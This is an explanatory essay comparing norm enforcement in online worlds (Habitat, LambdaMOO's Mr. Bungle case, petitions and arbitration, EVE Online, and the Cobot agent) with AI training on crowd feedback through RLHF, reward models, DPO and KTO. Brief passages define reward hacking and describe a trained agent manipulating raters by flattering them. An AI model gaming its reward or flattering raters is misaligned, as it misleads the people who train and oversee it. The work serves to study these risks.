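# Norm enforcement in player-run online worlds and what it shows about training AI on crowd feedback

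## How online worlds police conduct and how AI learns from users

A persistent world is an online environment that many people share and that keeps changing when any of them logs off. Some of these worlds are only text, while others show cities or galaxies, and the people in them trade, build, fight and hold elections. Because the same people keep meeting, they develop norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that they back with approval or punishment. These expectations may be unwritten or wrong. Much of the punishment is for griefing, which means playing to spoil the game for others.

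AI developers now collect similar judgements. Chatbot users press thumbs up or thumbs down on answers, and the developer uses those reactions to train later versions. Crowd feedback consists of votes, ratings, reports, rewards and punishments from many users rather than from hired or expert judges. Players of online games have been giving it for more than three decades, often with little direction from the companies that own the servers. AI developers can learn more from the players' experience the more closely a player's punishment resembles a training signal.

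### Code, operators and players

Habitat, which Lucasfilm Games began developing in 1985 for the Commodore 64 home computer, is a simple example of how an online world works. Morningstar and Farmer explain in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (1990) that each player's computer drew the scene and passed on commands, while a central system, the backend, kept the authoritative record of the world. When a player requested an action, the backend carried it out, updated the record, answered the player and notified everyone else in the same place. The prototype grew to around 20,000 locations, with its own money and banks.

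Code can enforce a rule by making the forbidden act impossible. A locked door in Habitat stayed shut for anyone without the key, so nobody had to catch or judge intruders. But programmers can only block acts that they foresee and that a machine can recognise. Habitat also had clubs, guns and knives, which worked the same way for robbers as for their victims.

Some designers still prefer this kind of limit to any policing. In BlockchainGamer.biz's *How EVE Frontier's game director is thinking about AI agents*, the director of the space survival game, who goes by FC Goodfella, says that a studio that fights bots only through detection and punishment enters an endless arms race. His example is multi-boxing, in which one person plays several accounts at once. The studio has made piloting so demanding that a player cannot look away from one ship to fly another, and it has not banned the practice.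 Fuel costs and imperfect scanner data are meant to limit AI agents and humans alike. The game is still in development, so there are no results yet to show whether this approach works.

The operator is the company or group of administrators that controls a world's servers and code and can overrule its players. Operators can warn, suspend and ban players. In Habitat, players could contact them through an object called the "Bureaucrat-in-a-box". Operators can also act on conduct that code can barely control, such as selling game money for real money, which changes hands outside the game. The makers of EVE Online, a space game that opened in 2003, have spent decades managing that trade, as Garratt notes in *For all humanity* (2026). Because players far outnumber operators, operators usually rely on players to report misconduct.

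Players can punish cheats themselves by refusing to trade with them, expelling them from groups, warning strangers about them, reporting them, voting against them or hunting them down. These sanctions have force because the world persists, so swindlers must live among their victims and have something to lose. Fenris Creations (2026), which makes EVE, describes it as a game where debts stay owed and players' reputations follow them. Players can also punish conduct that programmers did not foresee and administrators did not witness. However, there is no guarantee that the target did anything wrong, and a gang can use the same weapons to hunt a newcomer for fun that a posse would use on a thief.

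In practice, the three sources of enforcement overlap. When players report someone, the operator usually imposes the penalty. When they elect representatives, as EVE's players do, those representatives still need the operator to act. Only the players' actions produce crowd feedback, but the operator decides what form it can take by choosing which buttons and ballots to offer. A report button, for instance, records complaints but not the judgments of players who saw nothing wrong.

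### From reactions to a training signal

Suppose a game company offers newcomers an AI guide built on a language model, and a newcomer asks how to earn money fast. The newcomer gives the guide's answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or picks the better of two answers. The company stores this reaction with the question and answer as a number, such as +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. Training then adjusts the model's internal parameters in small steps to make approved answers more probable and disapproved answers less so, without anyone writing a rule about honest advice. The adjustments also change the model's answers to similar questions. Developers want this because they can't collect ratings for every question, but it means that a wrong rating affects those answers too.

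Commercial chatbots learn partly this way. Their providers often supplement paid annotators with feedback from ordinary users and periodically update their models on it, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025). Such methods are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Since people cannot rate everything a model might write, developers often put a second model in between. A reward model is a model that they train on people's judgements to predict how highly those people would rate an output, and then use to train another model. The usual formula for it comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score, s, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

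P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose answer A explains how to mine asteroids and scores 1.5, while answer B explains how to swindle other newcomers and scores 0.5. The difference is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose the advice on mining.

Training infers the scores from people's choices. Each choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a stronger push when the choice was unexpected. With the scores above, a vote for A widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73 people vote for A and 27 for B, the total pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1, so the gap reflects how the vote split.

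A score gap of 1 between A and B can come from 100 like-minded players who all waver, each choosing A about 73 times in 100. It can also come from a divided group in which 73 players always choose A and 27 always choose B, perhaps because the 27 belong to a guild of swindlers. The reward model ends up with the same scores in both cases. Bradley–Terry serves here as an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision or training signal, and its plain form discards the information about who disagreed with whom.

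Once the developer has a reward model, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the scores only predict what people would approve of, training can lead the language model to produce answers that score well in ways its designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Two newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses individually rated answers, so it needs no pairs. It raises the probability of answers marked thumbs-up and lowers the probability of those marked thumbs-down.

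Both methods still score answers, but without a separate model to compute the score. In Hillel and colleagues' version, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a fixed reference copy. An answer that has become twice as likely scores about 0.69, and one that has become half as likely scores about −0.69. DPO takes the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, multiplies it by a constant and puts it through the same curve as Bradley–Terry. KTO compares each answer's score with a baseline that measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference copy.

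The training method determines which kinds of user reaction a developer can use. An election between two candidates produces a preferred and a rejected option, which suits a reward model or DPO. A report against one player for one act resembles a single thumbs down, which suits KTO better.

### How far the two correspond

In this comparison, a report or a vote is a label, a penalty is a negative reward, and an electorate is a pool of raters. If the comparison holds, familiar problems of online worlds should also appear in training. For example, players may report a rival because he won. In that case the reports measure irritation more than conduct, and a developer who trained an agent on them would teach it to lose rather than irritate its opponents.

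Other problems concern who gives the feedback and when. Manipulation means giving or eliciting feedback so that it no longer reflects what raters would honestly and knowledgeably approve of. The manipulator may be a rater with an agenda, or the agent being trained, if flattery earns it more approval than help does. Factional capture occurs when an organised minority controls a collective decision, with more influence than its share of the people affected. A few hundred people who vote every day can outweigh many thousands who seldom vote, so a large user base may not protect against organised groups even if it dilutes the malice of lone users. Hillel and colleagues report that many developers have assumed such dilution happens, and they dispute it. Norm drift is change over time in what a group approves of, or in what a system trained on its feedback treats as approved. If a group's norms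 change after a model is trained on its votes, the model may keep applying the old ones.

The comparison between policing players and training AI is weakest at the penalty. Punished players can argue, appeal, take revenge or leave. A banned swindler is still inclined to swindle and may come back under another name, whereas training changes the AI itself, so if it works, the inclination is gone or at least much weaker. This is an advantage for the developer when the feedback is right, but it makes wrong feedback harder to notice. When a player feels unjustly banned, he and his friends complain and some of them quit, which gives the operator evidence that something is wrong. When users wrongly vote down an AI's answer, no similar protest alerts the developer, and the error goes into the next version of the model unless the developer looks for it.

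A ban removes one player from one world, while an update to a chatbot affects every later user of that model. Players also often give something up to punish others. Hunting a thief takes an evening and may mean losing a ship, while giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs down takes a second. Players who make that sacrifice presumably care about the offence, although they may also simply enjoy the hunt.

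These differences mostly concern what happens after people have given their verdict. Evidence from games should carry over best to the voting itself, because who votes, what they can see, how they organise and how votes are counted matter in much the same way whether people are judging a person or a model. The comparison is closer still for an AI agent that operates inside an online world and learns from its players, as Cobot did in the text world LambdaMOO.

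### DeepMind's plans for EVE Online

AI agents may soon operate among players again, on a larger scale. In May 2026 CCP Games, the Icelandic maker of EVE Online, split from its South Korean owner Pearl Abyss and renamed itself Fenris Creations. At the same time, it announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Google took a minority stake in it, according to Gematsu's *CCP Games rebrands to Fenris Creations following split from Pearl Abyss* (2026).

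EVE Online appeals to DeepMind because thousands of players share a single universe, with an economy and politics they have built up since 2003. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 21 August 2026) lists four things DeepMind wants to study there: continual learning, long-term memory, planning over weeks, months or years, and interactions among many agents. Continual learning means acquiring new skills without losing old ones, and the memory would span periods far longer than today's models can keep in context. The interactions include cooperation, negotiation and the social behaviour that emerges from them.

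The partners plan to move the work towards live players in stages, starting with an offline copy of EVE Online. The next stage is EVE Frontier, the game with the programmable structures and built-in costs that Goodfella described, where the researchers want to study how humans and agents can coexist. The partners would consider bringing the agents into EVE Online itself and EVE Vanguard, a first-person shooter in the same universe, only once the agents' capabilities are mature. Hilmar Pétursson, the chief executive of Fenris, told Garratt that "the AI needs to know the basics" first, as human newcomers do, and that he expects the collaboration to produce published papers.

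DeepMind and Fenris have not proposed using player feedback to teach an AI system ethics. The aims that Moufarek and Bolton list concern what agents can do, and neither describes a plan to train agents on players' votes, reports or retaliation. The closest thing they describe is Aura Guidance, a help system already in use. It uses Google's Gemini model to pass on answers that experienced players gave to beginners, so players supply it with facts rather than judgements about conduct.

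Fenris Creations has a wider plan of its own that comes somewhat closer to training AI on players' reactions. It announced on 7 August that it wants to observe autonomous agents in the live world of EVE Frontier, alongside real people and with lasting consequences. It named AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, among the fields the project might contribute to. It too did not say that players' reactions would train the agents. But people who meet an agent in a persistent world can shun it, report it or shoot at it, and presumably will when it breaks their norms. Anyone who later wanted to train agents to fit in would have many such reactions to use.

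The agents themselves are improving quickly. In October 2026 four Gemini 4 agents beat the block-building game Minecraft with no human intervention, sharing tips and mistakes as they went, as Dent reports in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (2026). That feat was separate from the Fenris partnership. The developers of EVE Frontier have also tried out AI pilots in a 320 km race, which they describe in EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?*

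Fenris cut jobs on the EVE Frontier team on 5 November and announced a second round on 30 November, this time in Reykjavík and, subject to consultation, in London, according to The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026). The company attributes the cuts to a change in business conditions, in a statement Kerr quotes in *Eve Online developer Fenris is cutting jobs across Reykjavík and London* (2026). Kaser notes in *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season* (2026) that the losses fall mainly on Frontier and Vanguard. Frontier is where DeepMind's agents were to meet live players first. Fenris says that all three games continue and that Frontier is moving to an open beta. It has not disclosed how many developers will lose their jobs.

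## LambdaMOO's experiment with self-government, 1992–1996

LambdaMOO is a text-only world that Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started in October 1990. Players read descriptions of a sprawling house and type what their characters say and do. They can also program the world from inside, and over the years they added rooms, board games and a working helicopter. By 1996, some years before Cobot arrived, it had about 6,000 registered characters. Players conducted their politics in writing and archived most of it. *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (Ludlow, 2001) collects two studies that draw on those archives, one by Jennifer Mnookin, who writes about law, and one by Charles Stivale, who was a player.

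At first Curtis and a few other programmers, the "wizards", ran everything. They set the rules, settled quarrels, and could "toad" a character, which on LambdaMOO means deleting it for good. Once more than 800 people a week were connecting, from almost 30 countries, the wizards could no longer keep up with the disputes. On 9 December 1992 Curtis announced that they would stop handling discipline and act only as technicians. Mnookin dates the announcement to early 1993, but the wizards gave the December date when they later reversed the policy.

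The game designer Raph Koster points out in *On Trust, Part III* that the wizards gave up their authority but kept all their abilities. They were still the only people who could delete a character, and players had no procedure for telling them to do it.

### The Mr. Bungle case

On a Monday night at the end of March 1993, a New York University student playing a character called Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll", a program that showed other characters doing things their players had not written. In the living room, the busiest place in LambdaMOO, he made it appear that two characters, legba and Starsinger, were being forced to take part in violent sexual acts. Others threw him out of the room, but the doll worked at a distance, and he continued until a player called Zippy shut him in a cage that blocked it. The journalist Julian Dibbell described the case in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village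 Voice, 1993). The woman in Seattle who played legba told him months later that she had cried while writing about it the next evening.

Players could already defend themselves with a command called @gag, which hid another player's words from the screen of whoever typed it. It would have stopped the two women from reading what Bungle wrote, but everyone else in the room would still have seen it.

Two days after the assault, legba publicly asked for Bungle's toading. Over the next day, as many as 50 players supported her and about a dozen objected, but the players had no rule for turning those opinions into a decision. Nobody had settled who counted as the community, how many voices were enough, or whether a wizard had to obey them. Some players wanted laws and courts first, since no written rule forbade what Bungle had done. Some wanted the wizards back in charge, and others thought players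 should rely on tools like @gag. The anarchists, legba among them, disliked punishment in principle and argued that toading was closer to a community turning its back on someone.

About 30 people met on 1 April to decide what to do about Bungle. He described the assault as a psychological exercise with no consequences for his real life. He then mixed remorse with sarcasm, and some of those present began to doubt that he deserved deletion. People drifted away without reaching a decision. Shortly before ten that evening, a wizard called JoeFeedback, who had said little at the meeting, deleted the character on his own authority. Most of the players who had spoken up probably approved, but the wizards had promised in December not to make such decisions themselves.

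The expulsion also failed to keep the man out. Within days a new character, Dr. Jest, was stuffing other players into a jar that held a miniature of Bungle. Toading removed only his LambdaMOO account, so he could register again with a new internet account. Players recognised him at once, and 52 of them signed a petition to remove him, but it had still not reached a ballot that December. After Dibbell's article appeared, according to Stivale, Dr. Jest began a campaign of abuse that included homophobic remarks. One of his targets brought a formal case, and he lost that character too.

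### Petitions and ballots

Curtis was away on business during the affair. When he came back, he read the arguments and decided to build a system of petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. He did not ask the players first, and some of the anarchists pointed out the irony of a dictator imposing universal suffrage.

Any character at least 30 days old could write a petition, and the software opened a public mailing list for debating it. With ten signatures, the author could submit it to the wizards for "vetting". A wizard checked that the petition covered a suitable subject, was precise enough to carry out, was technically feasible, would not endanger the working of the MOO, and was unlikely to conflict with real-world law. The rules forbade wizards from refusing a petition because they disliked it. A vetted petition became a ballot once its signatures reached 5% of the average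 number of votes cast on past ballots. Voting lasted two weeks, and a proposal passed if it received at least two votes in favour for every vote against.

Curtis and the players also built some ideas about good voting into the software. Players had to scroll to the end of a petition before they could sign it. Voters could change their votes until the last day, but could not see the split between yes and no until voting closed, which made tactical voting harder.

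By February 1996 players had passed 44 ballots. One gave experienced players a command to eject misbehaving guests for an hour, and another let players bar people they disliked from their rooms. Turnout on most ballots was only about 20% of the eligible players who logged in during the voting period. The results therefore reflect the views of players who cared enough about LambdaMOO's politics to vote, and other players may have had different views.

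Vetting petitions could prevent abuse. The wizards refused one that would have let players settle a dispute by playing Scrabble, because two friends could invent a dispute, agree that the winner would get extra disk space, and so bypass the board that rationed it. In AI training terms, the wizards had spotted an opportunity for reward hacking before anyone could use it.

But vetting gave the wizards more influence than the word suggests. The most ambitious reform, with a bill of rights and a legislature open to everyone, waited more than a year and never passed vetting because the wizards found too many details unclear. They may have been right, but the player who wrote it had no independent body to appeal to. The wizards also decided how to turn a successful proposal into code, and Mnookin argues that this necessarily gave them the power to interpret and shape it.

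A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions is in much the same position as LambdaMOO's wizards. It decides which ratings look like spam, whether a thumbs down counts against an answer's facts or its tone, and how much weight to give a thousand reactions from one country. Each of these seemingly technical choices changes what the model learns to treat as approved. When the wizards refused a petition, they posted their reasons on the petition's public list, and the author could revise the text and try again. Someone who presses thumbs down on a chatbot's answer gets no such explanation and cannot tell whether the rating counted.

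### What the two-to-one rule did

The best test of the voting rule was a ballot on virtual rape, prompted partly by the Bungle case. Its author proposed permanent expulsion as the recommended penalty. The definition covered violent or humiliating sexual acts against a character whose player had not explicitly consented. It applied to actions displayed in a character's name, as Bungle's were, but not to most of what characters said to one another.

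Players also voted on the opposite approach, a ballot that would have made free speech a basic right and barred disputes based only on the content of speech. Others thought the whole legal system was absurd and proposed "wiffle". Each player who joined in would get a toy bat, and anyone the others hit enough times would be automatically barred from LambdaMOO for 24 hours without a hearing. Another joke ballot would have dressed anyone who submitted a successful political petition in a boring suit and an ugly tie for three weeks.

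The table shows these votes along with two later ones on the wizards' return to power. The shares leave out abstentions.

| Ballot | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expulsion for virtual rape | 541 | 379 | 167 | 59% | Failed |
| Free speech as a basic right | 269 | 337 | not given | 44% | Failed |
| Wiffle | 345 | 376 | 268 | 48% | Failed |
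| Suit and tie for politicians | 304 | 404 | 253 | 43% | Failed |
| Approval of the wizards' return (1996) | 321 | 111 | 272 | 74% | Passed |
| Shutting LambdaMOO down (1997) | 95 | 1,406 | 68 | 6% | Failed |

The ballot on virtual rape is the only one in the table that failed despite majority support among those who voted for or against. To pass it, 73 opponents would have had to change sides. Even if all 167 abstainers had voted yes, it would have fallen just short of the required two-thirds, at 65%. With 920 people taking sides, 307 opponents, or about 5% of the registered characters, could block any proposal. A two-to-one rule makes it easy for a small faction to block a proposal, although it also makes it hard for one to impose a rule on everyone.

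LambdaMOO's procedure also treated norms very differently from a reward model. Suppose a developer treated each of the 920 votes as a choice between having the rule and not having it, and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to them. The rule would score about 0.36 higher than its absence, which is the natural logarithm of 541/379. Training would then push the AI model gently towards what the majority wanted. LambdaMOO's procedure in effect required a gap of at least 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because a rule needed twice as many votes for it as against it. Below that gap, the vote changed nothing.

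But doing nothing was also a choice, because it left in place whatever the code and existing rules allowed. A developer who discards every question on which fewer than two-thirds of raters agree makes a similar choice, since the model then keeps its previous behavior.

There are good reasons to require more than a bare majority before deleting people's characters. Some of the 379 opponents also did not object to the norm itself. Stivale explains that he did not approve of abuse but voted no because he thought the text drew too vague a line between abuse and play. A yes-or-no ballot could not record that distinction, and voters could not rank several drafts, as EVE Online's players later ranked candidates under the single transferable vote. So 59% measures support for one text and probably understates support for the norm behind it.

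Voters did pass a shorter statement. In a paragraph added to the official guide to manners, they declared that the community did not tolerate sexual harassment and that a single incident might lead to permanent expulsion. Players then argued in case after case about whether this was advice or law. Two-thirds of a divided electorate will more easily agree on a sentence they can read in different ways, but someone else then has to decide what it means, and on LambdaMOO that was whoever judged the next dispute.

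Repealing a rule also took two votes to one, so a rule could stay in force after most voters had turned against it, as long as slightly more than a third still wanted it. By 1996 almost everyone agreed that the system for settling disputes was failing. Some players, whom Mnookin calls formalizers, wanted stronger courts and clearer rights, while others, the resisters, wanted less law or none. Neither side could win two-thirds of the vote, so the system stayed in place.

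### Arbitrators and the crowd

Players had created that system by ballot. Anyone who had suffered an injury could bring a dispute against one other player. The two sides chose an arbitrator from volunteers who had belonged to LambdaMOO for at least four months, and if they could not agree, the system picked one at random. Each dispute had a public mailing list where anyone could comment on the facts, the penalty or the arbitrator's competence. The arbitrator could order almost any punishment inside the world, from a cut in disk space to toading. The other arbitrators then voted on the decision and overturned it if at least five opposed it and they outnumbered those who upheld it.

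Arbitrators' decisions set no precedent, so two people who had done the same thing could receive quite different penalties. An arbitrator could bind only the two parties to a dispute. If the dispute arose from a flaw that affected everyone, such as a command that was easy to abuse, the arbitrator could punish the person who had used the command but could not order its removal.

The cases against a player known as lucifuge show how much depended on the mailing lists. A player called Abraxas complained that lucifuge was moving other characters, without permission, to places such as "the cinder pile" and "Hell". The person behind lucifuge had already been punished several times under other names for nearly identical behaviour. Some players thought people should just use the command that refuses such moves, while others objected that this left the victims to deal with the problem. The arbitrator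 first proposed to reveal information about where lucifuge was connecting from. After the discussion on the list, he settled on a new penalty, "time-out", modelled on one used at his four-year-old's day care. For two months lucifuge could talk to people but use almost no other commands.

In a separate case against the same person, the penalty became harsher instead. The arbitrator first ordered a temporary ban, her colleagues overturned the decision, and she then expelled him permanently. The record does not show whether people on the lists persuaded the arbitrators with good arguments or the arbitrators gave way to whoever complained most. An arbitrator in another dispute resigned because he did not want to weigh "the opinions of masses" against his own judgement when he alone had heard both sides.

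If raters can see others' comments before they decide, a hundred matching ratings may contain much less information than a hundred independent judgements. But hiding the comments may also keep raters from learning something they need to know, such as that the person they are judging has done the same thing five times before.

Stivale reports that in a 1994 case against a character called SamIAm, the arbitrator withheld the charges and the names of the complainants, with a character called gru standing in for them. One complainant also contacted the administrator of the computer system that SamIAm's player used at work, and the player had to give up LambdaMOO altogether. SamIAm was suspended for six months without being able to defend himself. Stivale was the player's friend, and a wizard later denied that the procedure had been secret, so this account needs some caution.

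Around the time the suspension ended, a new character called Tchinek attacked the arbitration system. Arbitrators could not judge anyone with whom they had been in a dispute, so Tchinek filed and then withdrew a dispute against each of them. This followed the procedure exactly but left nobody eligible to hear a case against him. The wizards closed the loophole, and in April 1995 voters approved a wider rule. Under LambdaMOO's guide to manners, players who found a loophole in the social system should now petition for a repair instead of exploiting it. The new rule also extended one character's suspension to all of the same person's other characters.

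That was a sensible way to deal with offenders who came back under new names, but players could not enforce it alone, because character names were pseudonyms and only the wizards could look up the connection details and email addresses behind them. A company that takes feedback from anonymous accounts has the same problem when it tries to count people rather than accounts.

### The wizards take back control

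On 16 May 1996 the wizards announced that they would make social decisions again. Petitions and arbitration would continue, but the wizards could now reinterpret or veto ballots that had passed and veto arbitrators' decisions.

The wizards' main reason was that they had never found a clear line between technical and social matters. In an earlier dispute, a player had used up shared object numbers by creating and destroying hundreds of objects so that he could own number 93939. A wizard brought the case, and players argued about whether he could have treated it as a technical fault or had to go to arbitration like anyone else. Whatever wizards did in such cases, somebody accused them of breaking their promise. They complained of constant harassment and an "intolerably hostile working environment". Koster reads this as self-interest more than idealism, though he also credits them with offering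 the players a way to end LambdaMOO altogether.

That offer was a vote on shutting down LambdaMOO, which needed only a tie to pass. The level of support that the rape proposal had received would have been enough to close the world. In March 1997 players rejected the shutdown by 1,406 votes to 95, with the largest turnout in its history.

Players had earlier approved the wizards' return by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions. The vote is weak evidence that they preferred to be ruled, because the wizards would have stayed in charge whatever the result. One player compared it to "consenting to the sunrise every morning".

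Self-government seemed to have failed. Politics had become so bitter that many core members stopped logging in, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*. Mnookin finds that players wrote the detailed proposals that vetting required but still could not compromise. She thinks many accepted the wizards' return partly out of exhaustion.

But the players never really governed LambdaMOO. Curtis appointed the wizards, who vetted proposals, wrote the code, knew players' real identities and could switch off the machine. In 1995 players voted on whether to create a court that could review how wizards vetted and carried out petitions. Most voters supported it, but it failed because Curtis's system required two votes in favor for every vote against. The wizards also had a practical reason to keep control. LambdaMOO ran on a single computer at a single site, and whoever was responsible for that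 computer could not transfer their legal liability to the players.

The lack of power explains why the wizards could end the experiment with one announcement, but not the stalemate, since players passed binding rules 44 times. They disagreed most deeply over whether LambdaMOO was a society that needed courts or a game that courts would spoil, and a stronger court would not have settled that. A lower voting threshold might have broken the stalemate, but it would have let a narrow majority decide who could stay.

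After the reversal, players brought fewer disputes, and those with a grievance could again look for a sympathetic wizard. In January 1999, after an argument over an alleged conflict of interest, a wizard deleted Tchinek without a vote or a hearing.

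## An agent trained by LambdaMOO's players

In September 1999, eight months after a wizard deleted Tchinek, a program called Cobot, written by Charles Isbell of AT&T Labs and several colleagues, connected to LambdaMOO. It stayed in the Living Room, where Mr. Bungle had attacked legba and Starsinger, and the server treated it as an ordinary player. At first it mainly kept statistics on who talked to, hugged or kicked whom, and players could ask it who their closest companions were. On 10 May 2000 the researchers released a version that also acted unprompted and learned from players' reactions. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report what the program had learned by 10 October.

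Players trained Cobot directly with rewards and punishments, so the experiment shows what happens when a program learns from people who want different things and differ even more in how often they give feedback.

### How players trained Cobot

Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. One was to stay silent. Four others let it announce that it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two more started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which someone shouts a phrase such as "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same joins in. Cobot made one kind of roll call from a recently used noun and the other from a verb phrase. The last two actions were to remark on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet") and to introduce two players whom Cobot had never seen interact.

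Any player could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot attributed the reaction to whichever of its nine actions it had taken most recently. The researchers also counted gestures that players already used on one another, treating a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. If a player repeated a command, the values added up.

These signals were noisy. Cobot still answered questions and returned hugs as it had before the experiment, and not everyone could tell those replies from the actions it was learning to choose. A player who rewarded a witty answer might instead reinforce an unrelated action, such as quoting the sports pages. Players could also have other motives for hugging Cobot. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes players competing for a higher place on Cobot's list of favourite playmates, which ranked people by how much they interacted with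 it. One player boasted of how hard she had worked to overtake HFh, Isbell's character. A hug given to climb that list also counted as mild approval of whatever Cobot had just done.

Cobot could learn that a player's wishes depended on the situation. A player known as User O, for example, seems to have objected to roll calls mostly when they became repetitive. For each player, Cobot tracked how busy that player and the room were, how many of the player's usual companions were present, and which groups of verbs, such as "grin" and "smile", people had been using. It also tracked which room it was in and whether anyone had recently started a roll call or reused an old one. Another feature, which was always on, represented the player's general taste. Every feature had nine weights, one for each action, and a positive weight made that action more likely.

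The researchers chose to learn a separate policy for every player (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) and to have Cobot act on a mixture of the policies of those present. Players plainly had different tastes, so who was in the room mattered a great deal. A single policy trained on everyone's feedback would have had to learn this from fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month, with an on-off feature for each of about 250 players. Learning also had to be quick, because players who saw no effect would stop giving feedback. Finally, the researchers expected a few enthusiasts to supply much of the feedback and did not want them to control Cobot.

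The researchers did not leave every decision to the players. Before the launch, they and a few friendly players tested Cobot in a private room and settled how often it should speak unprompted. Once it was public, players could teach it to keep quiet only by punishing what it said, because when it chose to stay silent, nothing appeared on the screen for them to reward. Some complained about the clutter, and the researchers had to add blunter tools, including a command that let any player stop Cobot from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time. They also let a group of regulars order it to ignore particular people.

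### Falling rewards and successful learning

In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Players rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, or 5%. The feedback came from 254 players, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more.

For most of these players, the learned policy stayed close to an even choice among the nine actions. They had given Cobot too little feedback, and some may have had no consistent preference. A few had strong preferences. User S, with 69 feedback events, liked remarks on the state of the room, and the policy for S chose them with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for an even choice. User M, with 594 events, wanted roll calls, and M's policy chose them with probability 0.99. User P followed Cobot to its own room, where Cobot was usually alone, and trained it there. P's preferences in that room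 differed from those in the Living Room.

Cobot's average reward fell over time, although researchers normally expect the average to rise as a program learns. The total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, also fell.

Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. One is that players' tastes changed. LambdaMOO players prized novelty, and an object that delighted them in its first week could irritate them a few months later, so Cobot was always learning preferences that were already changing. The other is that people stop giving feedback once they have what they want. Suppose a player likes one in four of Cobot's actions and rewards half of those with a +1. The average reward is 0.125. After training, she likes nine in ten but rewards only one in twenty of those, so the average drops to 0.045. Anyone watching the average would think training had made Cobot worse, even though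 she now likes far more of what it does.

Users M and S gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had come to follow their preferences closely. This is consistent with the second explanation, but also with boredom. The researchers concede that changing tastes are hard to measure in such a setting, and their argument that tastes changed rests largely on experience of LambdaMOO.

The evidence that Cobot learned is better. For M, the researchers ranked the nine actions three ways, by how well M had rewarded each one, how likely the learned policy was to choose it, and how much more often Cobot took it when M was in the room. The three rankings agreed almost perfectly. When M left, Cobot went back to a more even mix of actions.

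This shows that Cobot followed M's feedback, but not that players were happier with it. The researchers had no control group, such as a second Cobot that chose its actions at random or one that pooled everybody's feedback, and they thought it virtually impossible to repeat an experiment in a living community. A silent player might have been content, bored, busy or annoyed enough to have given up, and the researchers could not tell which from the logs. This ambiguity matters for any system trained on voluntary reactions. If contented people fall silent, an action that suits everyone gets no reward, so training a program to maximize average reward favors actions that provoke reactions.

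### One player with a fifth of the feedback

User M made up 0.4% of Cobot's trainers but supplied about 19% of the feedback events. If the researchers had pooled the events with equal weight, M's influence would have been about 48 times an equal share. It would probably have been even greater in practice, because most other players' feedback showed no clear preference and would have partly cancelled out, while M's consistently favoured roll calls. A Cobot trained on the pooled feedback would also have kept starting roll calls after M logged off.

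M may not have intended any of this, and there is no sign that M organised anyone or gave dishonest feedback. An enthusiast who enjoys training a program can gain as much influence over pooled feedback as a faction that sets out to control it, so a developer who looks only for bad faith will miss the enthusiast's influence.

Keeping a separate policy for each player reduces the problem. Suppose M is in the Living Room with four players who have no preference among the nine actions, and Cobot gives the five policies equal weight. M's policy chooses a roll call with probability 0.99. Each of the other four does so with probability 2/9, or 0.22, because two of the nine actions are roll calls. The average is 0.38, so M still raises the chance of a roll call, but the 594 events together get only one player's share of the weight.

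That calculation is only an illustration, because Cobot's designers had in mind a more elaborate way of combining policies, for which they cite Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Shelton, who also worked on Cobot, starts from the problem that different people's rewards are not comparable. He imagines a television that picks programmes for whoever is in the room and gives each resident a dial for rewarding it. A resident who always turns the dial twice as far should not get twice the control. Cobot's players also differed in the size of their feedback, with M's averaging about 1.0 point per event and S's about 1.5.

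Shelton's algorithm therefore gives every user present the same total voting power and divides it among situations and actions:

π(x, a) = Σ α_s(x) v_s(x, a) / Σ α_s(x)

Here π(x, a) is the probability of action a in situation x, α_s(x) is the share of user s's voting power that goes to situation x, and v_s(x, a) is the part of that share that goes to action a. The sums run over the users present. The algorithm estimates from past rewards which policy each user would like best and which situations matter most to that user. It then adjusts everyone's votes until no user could do better by changing only their own votes, a state called a Nash equilibrium.

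Shelton tested this only in simulations, but one of them shows why averaging people's favourite policies can serve everybody badly. An agent moves around two loops that meet in the middle. One user rewards it for passing a door on the left loop, and the other for passing a door on the right. If the agent averages their favourite policies, it chooses its direction at random at almost every step and wanders near the middle. If it adds up their rewards, it circles one loop for ever and neglects the other user. Under Shelton's method, both users' votes go mainly to the junction, so the agent picks a loop at random there and then completes it quickly.

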